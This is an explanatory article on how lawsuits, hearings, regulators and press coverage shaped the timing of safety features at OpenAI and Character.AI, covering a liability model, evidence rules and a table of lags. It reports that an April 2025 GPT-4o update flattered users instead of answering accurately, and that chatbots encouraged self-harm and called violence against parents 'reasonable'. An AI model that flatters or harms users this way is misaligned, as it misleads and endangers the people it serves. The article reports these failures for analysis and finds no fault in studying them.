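# How lawsuits, hearings and press coverage shape the timing of safety changes at AI chatbot companies

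## What counts as a reactive safety change

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT on 2 September and released them on 29 September.

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT for advice and company in bad times, and some families have sued, blaming a chatbot for a relative's death or injury. Companies have often announced new safety features soon after a lawsuit, a legislative hearing or a damaging news story. Critics take the timing as a sign that these companies act only under pressure. The companies usually answer that the work was already under way. Both can be partly right about the same feature, so "reactive" needs a careful definition.

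A *reactive* change is one that a company makes because of outside pressure. An *anticipatory* change is one it makes because it knows that a law, hearing or ruling is coming. A *self-initiated* change follows from the company's own testing, monitoring or research. These definitions depend on the company's reasons, which outsiders can rarely observe, though they can observe dates. A *trigger* is the dated outside event that a change supposedly responds to, and the *lag* is the number of days from the trigger to the change's announcement or release.

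The two lags can differ widely. For the parental controls, the release lag is 34 days, while the announcement lag is seven days, or zero if one counts *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), where OpenAI promised such controls "soon" on the day of the suit. An announcement is also weaker evidence than a release. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, sorted thousands of press accounts of how organisations responded to AI failures, and caution that a reported response may be only a stated commitment.

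Different aspects of the parental controls could fit each of the three definitions. OpenAI stated in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had begun building tools for families "earlier this year". At the release, its head of youth wellbeing, Lauren Jonas, said the company had "felt urgency around this for a while", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death*. On that account, the project was self-initiated, but the timing looks more reactive. In its post on the day of the suit, OpenAI said it had planned to write about users in distress "after our next major update" but that recent cases had led it to speak sooner. It also took advice on the controls from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. If it was trying to meet rules it expected from them, part of the design was anticipatory. None of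 these statements included a dated plan, so it is unclear how far the work had got by 26 August. It is usually safer to call a feature's date or scope reactive than to call the whole feature reactive.

### Pressure and information

A lawsuit puts pressure on a company and also gives it information. OpenAI could learn from the Raines' complaint about a named user, a death and months of conversations. A conscientious company that hadn't known about the case might have changed its product after reading the complaint, even with no risk of having to pay damages. A company that cared only about damages might have made the same change. An outsider couldn't tell the two apart, because in both cases the announcement would come soon after the lawsuit.

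Complaints vary in how much new information they give a company. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. If that is right, much of the information was on the company's servers before he died, though perhaps no employee had looked at it. OpenAI also acknowledged on the day of the suit that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It therefore already knew about that weakness, and the suit most plausibly made addressing it more urgent.

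How to speed up slow safety work depends on why companies change their products. If they do so because they learn of a harm, faster reporting of harms would bring safeguards sooner, without lawsuits. But reporting alone would achieve little if companies make changes because they have something to lose.

### The four channels of pressure

Outside pressure reaches chatbot companies through lawsuits, government action, legislative hearings and the press.

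The first threat from a private lawsuit is financial. The Raines sued for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death, and sought punitive damages as well as compensation. They also sought an injunction requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, provide parental controls, cut off conversations about suicide methods, tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI released versions of the parental controls and the alerts to parents 34 days later. A company that adds such a feature voluntarily keeps control over its design, which it could lose under a court order. Even a suit that the company wins costs it legal fees and brings discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Plaintiffs in later suits can then use those documents.

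*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints filed against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. Private plaintiffs filed five, and the attorneys general of eight states filed the rest. The state suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. Florida had already sued in June, so OpenAI now has to answer many of the same claims in nine state court systems.

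Those state suits belong to the second channel, government action, as much as to the first. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse the company of keeping up a façade of safety and point to guardrails that users can easily get around. Advertising a safeguard therefore carries a legal risk, because a state can call the claim deceptive if the safeguard works badly. Governments can also investigate without suing, or pass laws that bind every company in the market.

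Hearings have the lowest direct cost to a company, since legislators cannot award damages at them. Legislators can, however, put testimony from executives or bereaved parents on the public record and build the case for a bill. Hearing dates are also known in advance, which makes hearings a natural occasion for anticipatory changes. An executive who expects hard questions would want to have a new feature to point to before testifying.

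Press coverage, which requires no court filing or vote, can drive away a company's users and business partners, damage its reputation, and lead to lawsuits or government action. The Raine suit followed a string of reports about harmful behaviour among heavy chatbot users, according to Claims Journal. Illinois and several other states began investigating Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional and celebrity personas, after a wrongful-death suit in 2024, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Because one event can lead to another, picking a single trigger for a safety change takes judgement, and a lag may look short only because the analyst measured it from the most recent event.

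Character.AI also gives some idea, though not a clear one, of how much pressure can cost a company. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its parent company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. The figures that the small blog Bot Mutiny relays from Koebler's reporting in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) support this. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. Legal costs made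 its finances worse, but the same lawsuits would do much less harm to a company that can raise new money easily.

### What a company can change

A company under pressure can respond without changing its product. It can deny the problem or fight in court, and Popchanovska and colleagues found such responses common enough to give them their own category, "Avoidance & Denial", separate from corrective measures. It can also try to shape the rules. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been trying to write state chatbot laws that exempt some of their key products. Such efforts are a response to a coming law, but they are not safety changes.

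The deepest product change a company can make is to retrain the model, which alters the answers themselves. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than the older GPT-4o. Engineers can make faster changes by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, or by routing sensitive conversations to a different model. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI promised this kind of routing for users who showed signs of acute distress.

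A *default protection* works without the user or a parent doing anything. OpenAI launched one in August 2026, which it announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It automatically moves people into a more restricted version of ChatGPT if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if the software estimates that they are under 18. The timing was again disputed. OpenAI presented the launch as building on its earlier work for teenagers, while ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reported it in the context of a series of lawsuits over young people's deaths and injuries.

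An *end-user tool*, by contrast, protects only those who find it and switch it on. The parental controls of September 2025 are mostly of this kind. As OpenAI explains in *Introducing parental controls*, a parent or teenager sends an invitation, the other accepts, and the parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is off limits or disable its voice, memory and image features. Linking the accounts also turns on content filters by default, and the teenager cannot remove them, but a family that never links its accounts gets none of these protections. A teenager can also unlink the accounts later, and the parent then receives a notice.

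Default protections for minors depend on *age assurance*, which covers any method of estimating or checking a user's age. OpenAI described its approach in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), two weeks after it announced the parental controls. It has said it will apply the teenage settings when it is unsure of a user's age, so some adults will presumably get restrictions meant for minors.

Alerts involve someone outside the conversation. When OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm on a teenager's account linked to a parent's, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case and contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification if it sees signs of acute distress. In July 2026 the company extended these alerts to cases where it bans a teenager's account for violent activity. It has been more hesitant to involve the police. In August 2025 it said it might report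 imminent threats to others but was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later it was working out when to call emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and it could not reach a parent.

Finally, a company can withdraw a product or close it to some users. Character.AI has restricted minors' access to some of its chatbot features. According to the Illinois Attorney General, 40 attorneys general objected in the bankruptcy case that these limits are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

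Some safety changes take much longer to make than others. OpenAI took about a day to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, while an age-prediction system takes months to build. A short lag may therefore mean only that the company chose a quick fix or already had a fix nearly finished, and a long lag could reflect either stalling or harder engineering. For this reason, it is best to compare lags between changes of the same kind.

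### How a model update normally reaches users

Most changes to a chatbot's behaviour come through routine updates that no specific event triggered. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes how the company makes these updates. Staff start with an existing model and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of signals scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

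OpenAI runs automated evaluations of the resulting candidate's performance in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also talk to it, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations follow, including *launch gates*, which a product must pass before release. In May 2025 the gates dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI tests the most capable models further for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. It then decides whether to release the candidate.

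Self-initiated changes should come from pre-release testing or from monitoring after release. But a test can block a launch only if the company makes passing it a condition of release. OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track progress than to stop releases, and it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them instead of answering accurately. The April 2025 GPT-4o update passed the checks and pleased users in the A/B test, but it was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company then promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good.

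## Why a company might wait for outside pressure

A company pays for a safeguard itself, while the harm the safeguard prevents would fall mostly on users. Liability law partly corrects this by making companies pay for harm they cause, but only if someone sues, and many victims never do. A company that cares only about its own costs therefore has a reason to put off safeguards until it is first sued.

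### The liability model

The standard version of this argument comes from the economist Steven Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Suppose that a party spends x on care. The probability of an accident, a(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm worth h. (Some of the letters here differ from Shavell's.) Society does best if the party minimises

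x + a(x) × h,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. The party should keep spending until another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. But victims sue only with probability p, and the party can't pay out more than its assets, y. A self-interested party therefore minimises

x + a(x) × p × min(h, y).

A company will spend too little on preventing harm if it might not be sued for the harm it causes, or if that harm would exceed its assets. Shavell expected that some victims would not sue when a harm is hard to trace to its source or affects many people slightly.

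For a single safeguard that a company either builds or doesn't, the model reduces to a simple rule. A company that counts only its own costs adds the safeguard when

C < p × L,

where C is the cost of the safeguard, p is the chance that someone traces the harm to the company, and L is the loss that follows, including damages, legal fees and lost business. The rule assumes that the harm will happen without the safeguard and won't happen with it.

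In an example with purely illustrative numbers, a safeguard costs $20 million, and the company would lose $200 million if someone traced the harm to it. If the probability of that, p, is 5%, the expected loss is $10 million, so the company waits. Then a first family sues, other families recognise their own experience in the news reports, and p rises to 30%. The expected loss is now $60 million, and the company builds the safeguard, because the expected loss exceeds the cost once p is above 10%. Neither the danger to users nor the cost of the safeguard has changed, and the company may have learned nothing new about its product.

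A company that waits this way could fail the courts' test of reasonable care. Under the Hand formula, which Weil sets out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The formula's probability is the chance of an injury, whether or not anyone traces it. If the injuries in the example are certain and also worth $200 million, skipping a $20 million safeguard is plainly negligent, even though at p = 5% it still saves the company money on average.

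The limit on assets matters most for smaller firms. If the company in the example could pay at most $50 million, its expected loss at p = 30% would be only $15 million, and it would keep waiting after the lawsuit. Shavell concluded that regulation works better than liability when suits are very unlikely or assets very small, because a company must follow a rule whether or not anyone sues. In less extreme cases he favoured using both, since regulators usually know less than companies about the risks of each product.

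### Why a first lawsuit can change the odds

The jump from 5% to 30% is invented, but there is reason to think that early cases do raise the risk of later ones. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that plaintiffs who blamed video games, fast food or social media for harm had mostly lost. Companies argued successfully that the victim's existing tendencies were to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen a suicide. A chatbot company could reasonably have expected the same protection. Then, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the suicide of a 14-year-old, a court subjected a chatbot to the kind of product-design analysis that other courts had used for social media (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026). George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) counts seven suits filed in California in 2025 that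 blame OpenAI for users' suicides.

Cases against other kinds of companies can also raise p. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Trial Sparks Reckoning for Product Design* (2026) reported during a Los Angeles trial of Meta and YouTube that a ruling against them could increase legal risk for AI products. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million, and in June 2026 the judge refused a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

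It would take about 33 awards of that size to reach the L in the example. A company certain to lose one $6 million case would still not spend $20 million to avoid it. If the model is right, companies that act after a first lawsuit are mostly responding to the prospect of many more lawsuits, or to losses outside court.

Differences in p might also explain why a company guards against some harms sooner than others. The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Publishers can recognise their own work in a chatbot's answers and can afford to sue, so p is high for copyright. A more innocent explanation is that refusing to reproduce a song lyric does little harm, while abruptly ending a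 conversation with a suicidal person could make things worse.

### What the formula leaves out

Besides engineers' salaries, a safeguard can cost a company revenue if it makes a product less engaging, because users may spend less time on it or move to a rival. *What Teen Accounts Show About Platform Design and Liability* (Ratcliff, 2026) describes how Meta executives rejected a proposal to make teenagers' accounts private by default after internal analyses projected a 1.9% fall in the time adolescents spent on the platform. Competition can also make it expensive to delay a launch. The Raines claim that OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 to stay ahead despite knowing the risks, and that its valuation then rose from $86 billion to $300 billion, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025). Much else contributed to that rise, but a $200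 million liability would seem minor to a company that expected even a small part of it to depend on the launch date.

Concern for its reputation can in principle push a company to make safety changes without a lawsuit, but pressure from customers probably also arrives late. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, because market forces and regulation already give their makers strong reasons to be careful. ChatGPT is widely used, but customers can only punish a company for harms they know about. Chatbot conversations are private, and many people first hear of a problem through a lawsuit or a news story.

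Staff may care about users for their own sake and push for a safeguard even when p is close to zero. They can also raise p. In 2021, Frances Haugen leaked hundreds of pages of Meta's internal documents, and congressional hearings followed.

The formula works worst for harms that nobody notices. If a chatbot made a million people slightly lonelier, few of them would know the cause. Knox and colleagues also point out that US tort law offers little to people whose injuries are purely emotional. To win, they would have to show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe emotional harm and acted beyond the bounds of human decency. Knox and colleagues suggest that some effects on users' relationships with other people may appear only over long periods and at large scale. A company that waits for a lawsuit over harms like these may wait indefinitely.

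### How the rules of evidence affect timing

Once a company has been sued, fixing the product could look like a confession, and lawmakers have long worried that this would discourage repairs. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence therefore bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The drafting committee's main reason for the rule was to avoid discouraging people from making things safer. It also reasoned that a repair isn't an admission of fault because, as an English judge argued in 1869, people can learn from experience without having been foolish earlier.

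The protection has limits. A court may admit the evidence for other purposes, such as challenging a witness's credibility or showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury in the case. If a chatbot company adds an age check in September, a family whose child was harmed in August could not use the check to prove a defect, but the rule would not stop a family whose child was harmed in October from doing so. The rule does not cover a safeguard that engineers designed before the injury but executives shelved.

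California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of the California Evidence Code excludes later precautions only as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court of California held that this does not cover strict liability, under which a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Darrell Ault was a passenger in an International Harvester Scout that plunged 500 feet into a canyon, and he blamed its aluminium gearbox. Three years after the accident the company switched to malleable iron, and the trial court let the jury hear about the change. The Supreme Court upheld that decision, calling it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would leave a product unimproved, and risk countless further lawsuits and a damaged public image, just to keep evidence of the improvement from a jury.

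Justice Clark dissented, arguing that manufacturers change products for many reasons, including cost and appearance, and that a jury that hears about a single change may wrongly treat it as an admission. The majority's view prevailed in California, and in *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing Co.* (1984) the court extended it to warnings that a company adds after an accident. Federal law took the opposite position in 1997, when an amendment to Rule 407 expressly barred plaintiffs from using changes made after an injury to prove that a product was defective.

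The difference matters for OpenAI because the Raines sued in a California state court, and their *First Amended Complaint* pleads both strict liability and negligence. Under *Ault*, they could try to use the parental controls introduced in September 2025 as evidence that the earlier ChatGPT was defective, but section 1151 would bar them from using the same controls to prove negligence. Ratcliff similarly argues that Instagram's Teen Accounts show that a safer configuration was feasible but don't prove that the company is liable.

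So in California a company has some legal reason not to add a safeguard after a lawsuit. OpenAI still announced its controls within a week, as the *Ault* majority would have expected. This is only one case, but it suggests that fear of creating evidence does little to delay safeguards once a suit is public.

### How discovery makes research costly

Fear of creating evidence may affect a company more at an earlier stage, when it decides whether to study a risk at all. Internal research can help a company fix its product, but plaintiffs can later obtain it through discovery. In the case that led to the $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube, the plaintiff's lawyers used company documents about the effects of beauty filters and compulsive use. One TikTok document described a "slot machine effect", according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears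 Trial*.

The earlier example shows how this could discourage a company from doing research. Suppose that a $1 million study would confirm the risk, and that p would rise from 5% to 15% because plaintiffs could obtain the study. The expected loss would then be $30 million, so the company would build the $20 million safeguard, for a total cost of $21 million. Without the study, its expected loss is only $10 million, so it is financially better off skipping the study. The result reverses if the study also leads to a $5 million fix, since the total cost is then $6 million.

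The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has long argued that companies respond to this incentive. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), she argued that because plaintiffs must prove a product caused their injury, a chemical manufacturer that never studies long-term effects deprives them of the proof. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), she adds that many corporations have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the research it depends on.

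Litigation against Meta has produced some direct evidence, though judges disagree about what it shows. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court examined four sets of messages from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers discussed their lawyers' advice to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their research on teenagers. Williams found that the purpose of the advice was to limit Meta's liability. She ordered Meta to hand over the documents because there was probable cause to believe that it had sought the advice to obscure its liability, but she did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

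In California, a federal magistrate judge rejected a similar attempt by state attorneys general to obtain lawyers' messages about changes to a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce the original deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). The D.C. Court of Appeals then declined to overturn Williams's ruling in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had filed a brief supporting Meta. Companies therefore can't be sure that their lawyers' advice about research will stay private, and they should expect plaintiffs to see much of the research itself.

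Liability doesn't always discourage research. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) cites a study in which low to moderate expected liability encouraged research and development, and only very high liability reduced it. That finding concerns research in general, which includes work on safer designs. A company probably has the strongest incentive to avoid studying a harm when it expects a study to confirm the risk but not to reveal a cheap solution.

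### The case for learning from deployment

Companies explain the same timing differently. They say some harms appear only when real people use a product, so the responsible course is to release it carefully, watch what happens and correct mistakes quickly. OpenAI made roughly this argument on the day of the Raine suit. It acknowledged cases "where content that should have been blocked wasn't", as Gizmodo reported, and said it was changing its models accordingly. In court, it later called Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT "unforeseeable", among other things (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*).

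A good statistical argument supports this view. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million. Testers who run 10,000 conversations before release have only about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such answers daily. Some failures also depend on a relationship that builds over months, which is hard to reproduce in a test. Popchanovska and colleagues note that red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can miss behaviour that emerges over time. Drug trials are likewise too small to catch very rare side effects, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval.

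Acting early can do harm, because a company that guesses at a danger may build the wrong safeguard. If it made a chatbot refuse all talk of suicide, for example, it could turn away people who find it easier to confide in a machine, and it wouldn't know how many until it had data from real use. A company can also warn late in good faith. In *Schelbauer*, Butler had received no complaints of accidents from excess oil before an ironworker slipped on one of its oily roofing panels.

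This explanation fits an extension of Shavell's model in which parties may underestimate the harm they could do and so take too little care, even if victims are certain to sue. A conscientious company that counts every dollar of harm to users as its own loss might first estimate the expected harm at $10 million and not build the $20 million safeguard. If it raised its estimate to $60 million after reading a complaint, it would build the safeguard, just as the self-interested company does when p rises.

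But learning from deployment is a good defence only for a company that watches for problems. A company with access to its users' conversations should often find a serious problem before a plaintiff's lawyer does. If the Raines are right that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of their son's messages, the monitoring worked but no correction followed. The approach also suits mistakes that can be reversed, such as the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew within days. The case for testing before release is much stronger where a failure could kill someone.

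### Where the two explanations differ

A company might make a safety change soon after a lawsuit because it had been waiting for outside pressure or because it had only just learned of the risk, so a short lag doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The most direct evidence is what the company knew beforehand. If it was waiting, its records should show the risk well before the lawsuit, perhaps with a proposed safeguard and a reason for rejecting it. If it was learning, the risk should first appear in its records shortly before the change. A lack of early records is harder to interpret, because a company that chose not to investigate would also have none.

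A company's choice of safeguard is also evidence of its motive. A company that wants to reduce its legal and political exposure will probably prefer features that are cheap to build, easy to show to a judge or senator, and unlikely to reduce usage. If it has discovered a fault, it will probably try to repair it even if few outsiders will notice. ChatGPT's parental controls fit the first description fairly well. The advocacy group CHILD USA called them a meaningful shift but criticised their opt-in structure and reliance on imperfect detection. Yet cheap features are often quick to build, so even a conscientious company might release them first. A better test is whether the company goes on to make slower repairs, such as retraining a model so that its safeguards hold up in long conversations.

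Finally, the two kinds of company will probably behave differently once attention fades. If p falls back below the tipping point, a company that acted only because of p has no reason to keep the safeguard. The Raines allege that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's self-harm protections through model updates before their son's death, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*. But loosening a restriction isn't always a bad sign. Fox News reported that OpenAI planned to relax some content limits for adults who verify their age, which could be sensible if the limits had been too broad. To judge such a change, we need to know whether the company measured the effects first and whether it would have made the same change with the public still watching.

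## Dates of lawsuits, hearings and orders set against dates of safety changes

Character.AI and OpenAI have the fullest public records of safety changes after lawsuits. Most lags in the table start from the nearest prominent event. Several of these starting points are debatable because lawsuits, hearings and government demands often came within days of each other.

| Trigger | Date | Safety change | Announced | Released | Lag to announcement | Lag to release |
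|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Character.AI* | | | | | | |
| Garcia suit | 22 Oct 2024 | Safer model behaviour for minors | 22–23 Oct 2024 | 12 Dec 2024 | 0–1 days | 51 days |
| Texas suit | 9 Dec 2024 | Separate model for teenagers | 12 Dec 2024 | 12 Dec 2024 | 3 days | 3 days |
| Texas suit | 9 Dec 2024 | Parental controls | 12 Dec 2024 | 25 Mar 2025 | 3 days | 106 days |
| Senate hearing | 16 Sep 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | 29 Oct 2025 | Due by 25 Nov 2025 | 43 days | Up to 70 days |
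| *OpenAI* | | | | | | |
| Raine suit | 26 Aug 2025 | Parental controls | 26 Aug 2025 (details 2 Sep) | 29 Sep 2025 | 0 days (details 7) | 34 days |
| Raine suit | 26 Aug 2025 | Trusted Contact for adults | 26 Aug 2025 (as an idea) | 7 May 2026 | 0 days | 254 days |
| Senate hearing | 16 Sep 2025 | Age prediction | 16 Sep 2025 | 20 Jan 2026 | 0 days | 126 days |
| Florida suit | June 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | 18 Aug 2026 | 18 Aug 2026 | 49–78 days | 49–78 days |
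| *Regulators' actions* | | | | | | |
| Italian order on Replika | 2 Feb 2023 | Filters on erotic role-play | No clear date | Early Feb 2023 | Unclear | Days at most |
| Italian order on ChatGPT | 30 Mar 2023 | Age question and privacy controls | 28 Apr 2023 | 28 Apr 2023 | 29 days | 29 days |
| UK regulator's demand to X | 5 Jan 2026 | Grok image tools on X for paying users only | 9 Jan 2026 | 9 Jan 2026 | 4 days | 4 days |
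| UK regulator's demand to X | 5 Jan 2026 | Block on undressing real people in images | 14 Jan 2026 | 14 Jan 2026 | 9 days | 9 days |

Both companies announced safety changes within three days of the private lawsuits, but took from three days to more than eight months to release them.

Even the longer lags don't include the time between a harm and a lawsuit. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, 137 days before his parents sued and 171 days before the release of parental controls. Families need time to find the conversations and a lawyer, which delays safety changes further if a company waits for a complaint before making them.

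### Character.AI: from a safety post to a ban

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14, after months of conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The case became widely known the next day, when Common Sense Media (2024), which campaigns on children's use of technology, published a response calling it "today's news".

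Character.AI's safety post was ready by 5:30 on the morning of 23 October, the time given on an article summarising it, *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024). The company presented the new features as part of its work on safety over the previous six months. If so, the work began around April 2024, well before the suit but after Setzer's death. The post did not mention the death, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, but the company linked to the post from a message of condolence on X, and so offered the changes as a response to the death.

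Character.AI made a second round of promises within a month. Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots* that the company had issued a "roadmap" for a safer service, especially for younger users. Garcia's was still the only suit of its kind against the company, so the most likely new trigger was press coverage of the disturbing chatbots users had created on the site.

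On 9 December 2024, two Texas families sued Character.AI over its chatbots' treatment of a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old. According to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*, they alleged that a chatbot had told the 17-year-old that murdering his parents was a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time. The families asked a judge to shut the service down until the company dealt with the dangers. Three days later, the company announced a separate, more conservative model for teenagers.

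That three-day lag is misleading. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* reported that the company said it had developed the model over the past month, which means work began several weeks before the Texas suit. In October, the company had also promised to change its models for minors to reduce their exposure to sensitive or suggestive material, and in December it described the new model's purpose in much the same terms. The teen model therefore looks more like the company fulfilling, 51 days later, a promise it made after Garcia sued. The Texas suit could have affected the announcement date, but it can't have prompted the project.

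Some of the features Character.AI announced in December were not new. Its October announcement had already included a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line, so counting announcements without checking their contents would count that safeguard twice.

The teen model was nominally a default protection, but it depended on users reporting their own ages. The company told CBS News only that it had tools to stop people from retrying with a different age after failing the first check. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told Axios that models for this kind of entertainment should be "fun to talk to" and that the company wanted the service to be engaging and safe. Those aims can conflict, because a chatbot that plays a villain or a lover convincingly has to say things that a cautious assistant wouldn't.

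Character.AI took longer to add parental controls. It promised them for the first quarter of 2025 and met that deadline on 25 March with a weekly email that told parents how long a teenager had spent on the service and with which characters. The teenager had to add the parent's address first, so the email would not have reached parents who didn't know the account existed. Axios noted that none of the parents in the two suits had known that their children used Character.AI.

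Bloomberg Government reported that in May 2025 the judge in the Garcia case allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. The company's most drastic restriction came five months later, after pressure from several other sources, although under the liability model the ruling should have mattered a great deal.

On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to hand over information about how their chatbots affected children. More families sued Character.AI in mid-September. On 16 September, Garcia and one of the Texas mothers testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing on the harm done by chatbots. California enacted a law on companion chatbots on 13 October, and on 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions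 for minors.

The next day, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025). Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and reduce that limit in stages. It also announced a new age-assurance system, more than ten months after it launched a teen model that relied on self-reported ages.

The company announced this ban one day after the Senate bill, 16 days after the California law, 43 days after the hearing, 48 days after the FTC's order and 372 days after Garcia's suit, so the lag depends on which event is treated as the trigger. The one-day lag is the least plausible measure of the company's response, because an age-assurance system and a phased shutdown take longer than a day to design. The company may have known the bill was coming, however. It said it had acted after hearing from regulators, safety experts and parents, which amounts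 to admitting that outside pressure played a part. Garcia said the change had come too late.

The ban also went further than anything the company had offered before. A pop-up barely reduces use, while banning a product's main activity for a whole age group must reduce it a good deal. Character.AI resisted that loss for a year and accepted it once lawmakers were considering a ban for every company. At that point it faced less risk of losing teenagers permanently to rivals, and it could still design the replacement service itself.

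In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms. The families would not have to go through a trial, but no jury would hear testimony in their cases about why Character.AI had made each safety change when it did.

### The Raine case and OpenAI's first five weeks

The Raines' suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), Adam Raine mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources but often didn't.

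OpenAI's post on the same day described both existing safeguards and plans at very different stages. The company said it was already adjusting the thresholds of its classifiers, the software that detects harmful content, because the classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It was working on a GPT-5 update to help ground people who were losing touch with reality, and was only "exploring" ways for ChatGPT to contact someone a user had chosen in advance.

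In a more specific post on 2 September, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and set out a 120-day programme that would run to the end of the year. OpenAI said the work had "already been underway" and that it was publishing its plans early so that people would not have to wait for launches to see them. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, dismissed the plans as vague promises and said that OpenAI should have taken a product it knew to be dangerous off the market.

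A public deadline makes a promise easier to enforce. OpenAI released the controls 27 days after promising them within a month. On 26 August it had said only that they would come "soon", and the family could not have held it to that.

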